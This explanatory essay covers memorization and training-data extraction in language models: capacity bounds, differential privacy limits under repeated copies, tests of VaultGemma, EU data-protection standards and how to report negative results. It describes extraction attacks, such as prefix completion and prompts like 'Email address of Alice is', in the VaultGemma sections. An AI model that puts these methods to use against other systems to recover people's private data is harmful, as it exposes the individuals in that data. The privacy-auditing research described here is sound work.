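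At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the earlier figure of 277 bits for a distinctive 64-token passage, it would have room for about 104 million unrelated passages, or 0.04% of its training text. It therefore cannot have memorized most of that text.

The figure of 3.6 is itself a lower bound, as the paper acknowledges, because training may not find the weights that store the most. In other set-ups, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tests adapters, the small sets of weights that developers often add for fine-tuning. For several models, the measured value was zero on the largest dataset because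 the measure ignores sequences that the adapter has only partly learned. Only the file size gives a certain upper limit. At 16 bits per weight, an 8-billion-weight model can hold at most 128 billion bits, enough for about 0.2% of the training text.

Neither ceiling shows whether a model has stored a particular document. A distinctive 100,000-token novel contains about 433,000 bits, so a capacity of 28.8 billion bits has room for about 66,000 such novels. Averages have the same weakness. On carefully deduplicated web text, the paper found that as the training set grew, the share of training passages that a model completed fell until it matched the share for unseen passages. Greedy decoding therefore detected no memorization on average, but a few memorized passages would barely change that average.

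### Differential privacy

Privacy audits give a lower bound on ε, while a proof of *differential privacy* gives an upper bound. Let A be a training procedure with some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible models,

P[A(D) in E] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) in E] + δ

In the *pure* form, δ is zero. The guarantee also covers anything someone later does with the model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, so E can be an event such as "the model produces this account number at least once in a million attempts".

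Suppose ε is 2 and a text would have a probability of 10⁻²⁴ if the model had never seen it, about the chance of guessing 24 random digits. Adding one copy to the training data can multiply that probability by at most e², or 7.4. A second copy can multiply it by 7.4 again, so with k copies the largest possible factor is e^(2k):

| Copies in the training data | Largest factor | Highest possible probability |
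|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 5 | 22,000 | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 25 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 0.5% |

If the training data contains only one copy of a text, the guarantee keeps the probability of extracting it too low for extraction to be practical. With 25 copies, the guarantee allows a probability high enough that a few hundred attempts would probably produce the text. Both probabilities are upper limits, and the actual probabilities after training may be much lower.

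Differential privacy limits how much training raises a probability, and a text that was likely to begin with can still come out. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, make this point with a published bound on an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record:

chance with the model ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

where p₀ is the chance without it. At ε = 2, a p₀ of 10% allows up to 45%, and a p₀ of 50% allows up to 88%. They conclude that differential privacy does not prevent extraction, which is right if extraction means any output that matches protected text. It is less of an objection to a claim of absence, because a model that completes a stock phrase by general skill has not memorized it.

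They propose using the rank of each correct token among the model's choices to measure directly how hard a passage is to extract. A token in fourth place can't have a probability above one quarter, because three others are at least as likely. If 47 tokens of a 50-token passage rank first and three rank fourth, the passage has a probability of at most 1/64 under any temperature or top-k setting, so extracting it takes at least 64 attempts on average. This upper bound is computed from a finished model and holds across those decoding settings, but not across prompts. It uses the text that precedes the passage as the prompt, which worked best in their experiments on a fine-tuned GPT-2, but a different prompt could do better on another model.

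*Certified unlearning* applies the same kind of guarantee to deletion. The distribution of the unlearned model must be within a factor of e^ε, plus δ, of the distribution of a model retrained without the data. Some of the methods that Xue and colleagues describe add noise to hide the difference. Others use the matrix of second derivatives of the loss to estimate how retraining would have changed the weights. For a model with a billion weights, that matrix has 10¹⁸ entries, so developers would have to approximate it. The proofs also usually assume a much simpler loss function than a language model's. Gradient ascent and the other methods in the recovery experiments have no such guarantee. Even certified unlearning guarantees only what retraining would achieve, so it doesn't cover copies of the data that the developer failed to delete.

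### The unit of protection

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record, which could be a sentence, a document or everything that one person has written. If each record is a document and someone's address appears in 25 of them, each document has the full protection shown in the first row of the table, but the address has only the protection shown in the last row.

Using differential privacy only in fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorized private details in pretraining.

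Google trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A long document fills several sequences, and short ones share a sequence. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources. Each repeat counts as a separate record. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. They add that protecting each user would be a better choice where the data clearly belongs to particular users.

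Because δ is not zero, the permitted probabilities are higher than in the table. Applying the definition k times gives a limit, for a text that is practically impossible to guess, of about

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For VaultGemma, this is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ with one copy and about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with seven. With 13 or more copies it exceeds 1, so the stated guarantee no longer sets a limit. A calculation designed for VaultGemma's training algorithm might give a tighter limit.

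The protection lowers the model's performance. VaultGemma scored 11.24 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 39.75 for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size.

### Two tests of VaultGemma

Google also ran the standard discoverable extraction test on about a million passages spread evenly across the training sources. It found no exact matches and no continuations within an edit distance of 10%. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had some detectable memorization.

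If the passages were drawn independently, finding no matches in a million implies, with 95% confidence, that this probe would succeed on fewer than about 3 in a million passages from the same mixture. This is strong evidence about typical training text, but a sample of this kind contains few heavily repeated passages, which the guarantee protects least.

In 2026 Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, went looking for such passages. They used a benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, of which 14,460 were still usable after conversion to VaultGemma's tokens. Each passage appears at least five times in the Pile, and its first half has only one continuation there. The share that each model reproduced was:

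| Model | Exact, one greedy attempt | Within 10% edits, one greedy attempt | Exact, best of five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |

Most of the change from Google's zero came from the choice of passages, since a single greedy attempt had a 7.6% success rate and extra attempts added 2.2 percentage points. Both results can be right if Google's sample contained very few passages like these. If at least about 1 in 25,000 passages were of this type, a sample of a million would probably have produced at least one match at the 7.6% rate.

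Diwan and colleagues excluded suffixes that repeat themselves, but they did not control for other predictable text by testing similar passages that VaultGemma had never seen. They also couldn't confirm that the passages they did test were in its training data, which Google has not published. Some of the 7.6% may therefore be boilerplate that any competent model would complete. Suitable controls are hard to find because text that common is in nearly every web crawl. One option would be standard code snippets for software released after the model was trained.

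At least one hit needs no control. Given the first half of a *hash*, a string of characters computed from a file, VaultGemma produced the second half. Nobody can predict one half of a hash from the other, so the model must have stored this one. If the missing half was 80 bits long, as in the common SHA-1 format, the chance of guessing it was about 10⁻²⁴.

This result does not conflict with the guarantee. If the snippet appeared only once in the training data, the probability of producing the hash would be at most about 1 in 9 billion, so a single copy can't plausibly explain the result. But developers paste such snippets into many web pages, and with 13 or more copies the stated guarantee allows any probability. Diwan and colleagues describe Google's evaluation as consistent with protection for each record. Their study does show, however, that "no detectable memorization" can't be read as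 a description of the whole training set.

It is harder to say how much differential privacy reduced memorization of repeated text. VaultGemma's exact rate was about 30% lower than the other two models', but Gemma 2 2B is twice its size and Llama trained on different data. VaultGemma is also worse at predicting text in general, so it would complete less boilerplate even if it had memorized just as much. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses a cleaner design, fine-tuning each of four models, including VaultGemma, in three ways: without privacy measures, with limits on each example's influence, and with both limits and noise. It then measures how often text must be repeated before it can be extracted.

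Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 short prompts, such as "Email address of Alice is", and found details of real people in two of the replies. This is much weaker evidence. The prompts combined six templates with ten names, so at most 60 were different. Greedy decoding should give the same reply whenever a prompt is repeated, so the two hits could be the same reply. The researchers say the result is not calibrated evidence of memorization.

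### What data-protection authorities require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a reason to argue that their models are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, set out its test in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Authorities should decide case by case, and a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in that data:

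- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not.

Both assessments take into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. This standard is looser than requiring zero information, because it excludes far-fetched attacks. The EDPB gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant", but a low average risk is not enough, because a model fails the standard if even one person is exposed. A capacity limit or a low extraction rate across a million passages therefore can't show on its own that a model meets the standard.

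The EDPB likewise holds that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It therefore expects authorities to look also at how the developer made the model, including the choice of sources, the filtering of personal data and the use of differential privacy. Ideally, the documentation would include the ratio of training data to parameters and reports on who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. The EDPB treats no single item as conclusive. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has failed to meet its duty of accountability, so the burden of proof does not rest on the person whose data may be in the model.

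In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of more general guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and took public comments on it until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from the data. The third condition can fail if someone can obtain new information about a particular person by prompting a model.

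The draft suggests testing whether an inference depends on someone's data by comparing two versions of the model, one made with that person's records and one without. If the inference works equally well in both, it comes from knowledge about people in general. Exact unlearning and differential privacy use the same comparison, but here the unit of protection is the person. A guarantee for each 1,024-token sequence, like VaultGemma's, therefore protects someone well if they appear in one sequence, but possibly not at all if they appear in dozens. The draft also recommends repeating the assessment periodically because attacks improve.

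### What tests of unlearning can establish

Xue and colleagues reach similar conclusions in their research on verifying unlearning. They cite a model that passed one check and failed another, and warn that a provider could publish only the checks its model passed. They also warn that a provider could deceive some checks while secretly keeping the data's influence on the model. A provider can address the concern about selective publication by committing to its tests before running them. Addressing the deception requires someone other than the provider to observe the deletion.

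Mazhar and Galhotra write that passing every test reduces the known risks but does not prove that nothing leaks. In their experiments, averages hid some of the remaining influence. For example, education seemed to matter little in a model that predicts drug use, because it raised the predicted risk by one route and lowered it by another. They suggest reporting levels of assurance instead of a pass or fail, and stating what a given number of queries can cover.

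### How to word a negative result

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its letters and wants to know whether the model stores one patient's ten-digit number. Before training, the hospital adds 200 invented letters, each with a random number. Half of them appear once in the training data and half appear eight times. After training, the hospital computes the probability the model assigns to each number given the preceding text, and sets a detection threshold using letters the model has never seen. The test detects 4 of the 100 numbers that appeared once and 93 of the 100 that appeared eight times, but it does not detect the patient's number.

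If the patient's letter appeared eight times, the miss is good evidence that the model does not store the number, provided the real letter resembles the invented ones. If the letter appeared once, the miss is very weak evidence, because the test missed 96 of the 100 planted numbers with the same exposure. The hospital doesn't know how many of the planted numbers the model kept, so it can only place the test's sensitivity between 93% and 100% for numbers that appeared eight times, and between 4% and 100% for those that appeared once.

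The hospital could report the result like this:

> The model, when given the text before the patient's number, assigned the number a probability below the threshold set on unseen letters. The patient's letter appeared once in the training data. The same test detected 4 of 100 invented numbers that appeared once in that data and 93 of 100 that appeared eight times. The testers had the model's weights, used one prompt per letter and did no further fine-tuning. The model may still store the number in a form that another prompt or further training would reveal.

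Each part lets a reader judge the failure to detect the text. The description of the probe should include the prompt, the decoding or scoring rule, and the threshold. The results on planted items should come from items that match the text in question in kind and number of copies, because an average over all 200 letters would have suggested a sensitivity of at least 48.5% and hidden the difference.

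The number of queries matters most when testers can see only the model's output. If a text doesn't appear in n independent attempts, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is no higher than about 3/n for that prompt and those settings. After 10,000 failed attempts, that limit is 0.03%. The probability could still be 0.01%, in which case someone making 30,000 attempts would probably see the text.

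A description of the testers' access should include the model version, whether filters were on, and whether the testers could see probabilities or weights. If they fail to find stored content in a filtered chatbot, the result supports a claim only about that chatbot on the date of the test.

Writers should state an upper bound in a separate sentence, along with its conditions. Someone with the data can check the claim "We did not train on this document, and a search that ignored capitals and punctuation found no shared run of 20 words". They can also check the claim "no single 1,024-token sequence can raise the probability of any output by more than a factor of 7.4, plus 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰". In contrast, "The model has 0% memorization" combines a test result with a claim about everything that was not tested.
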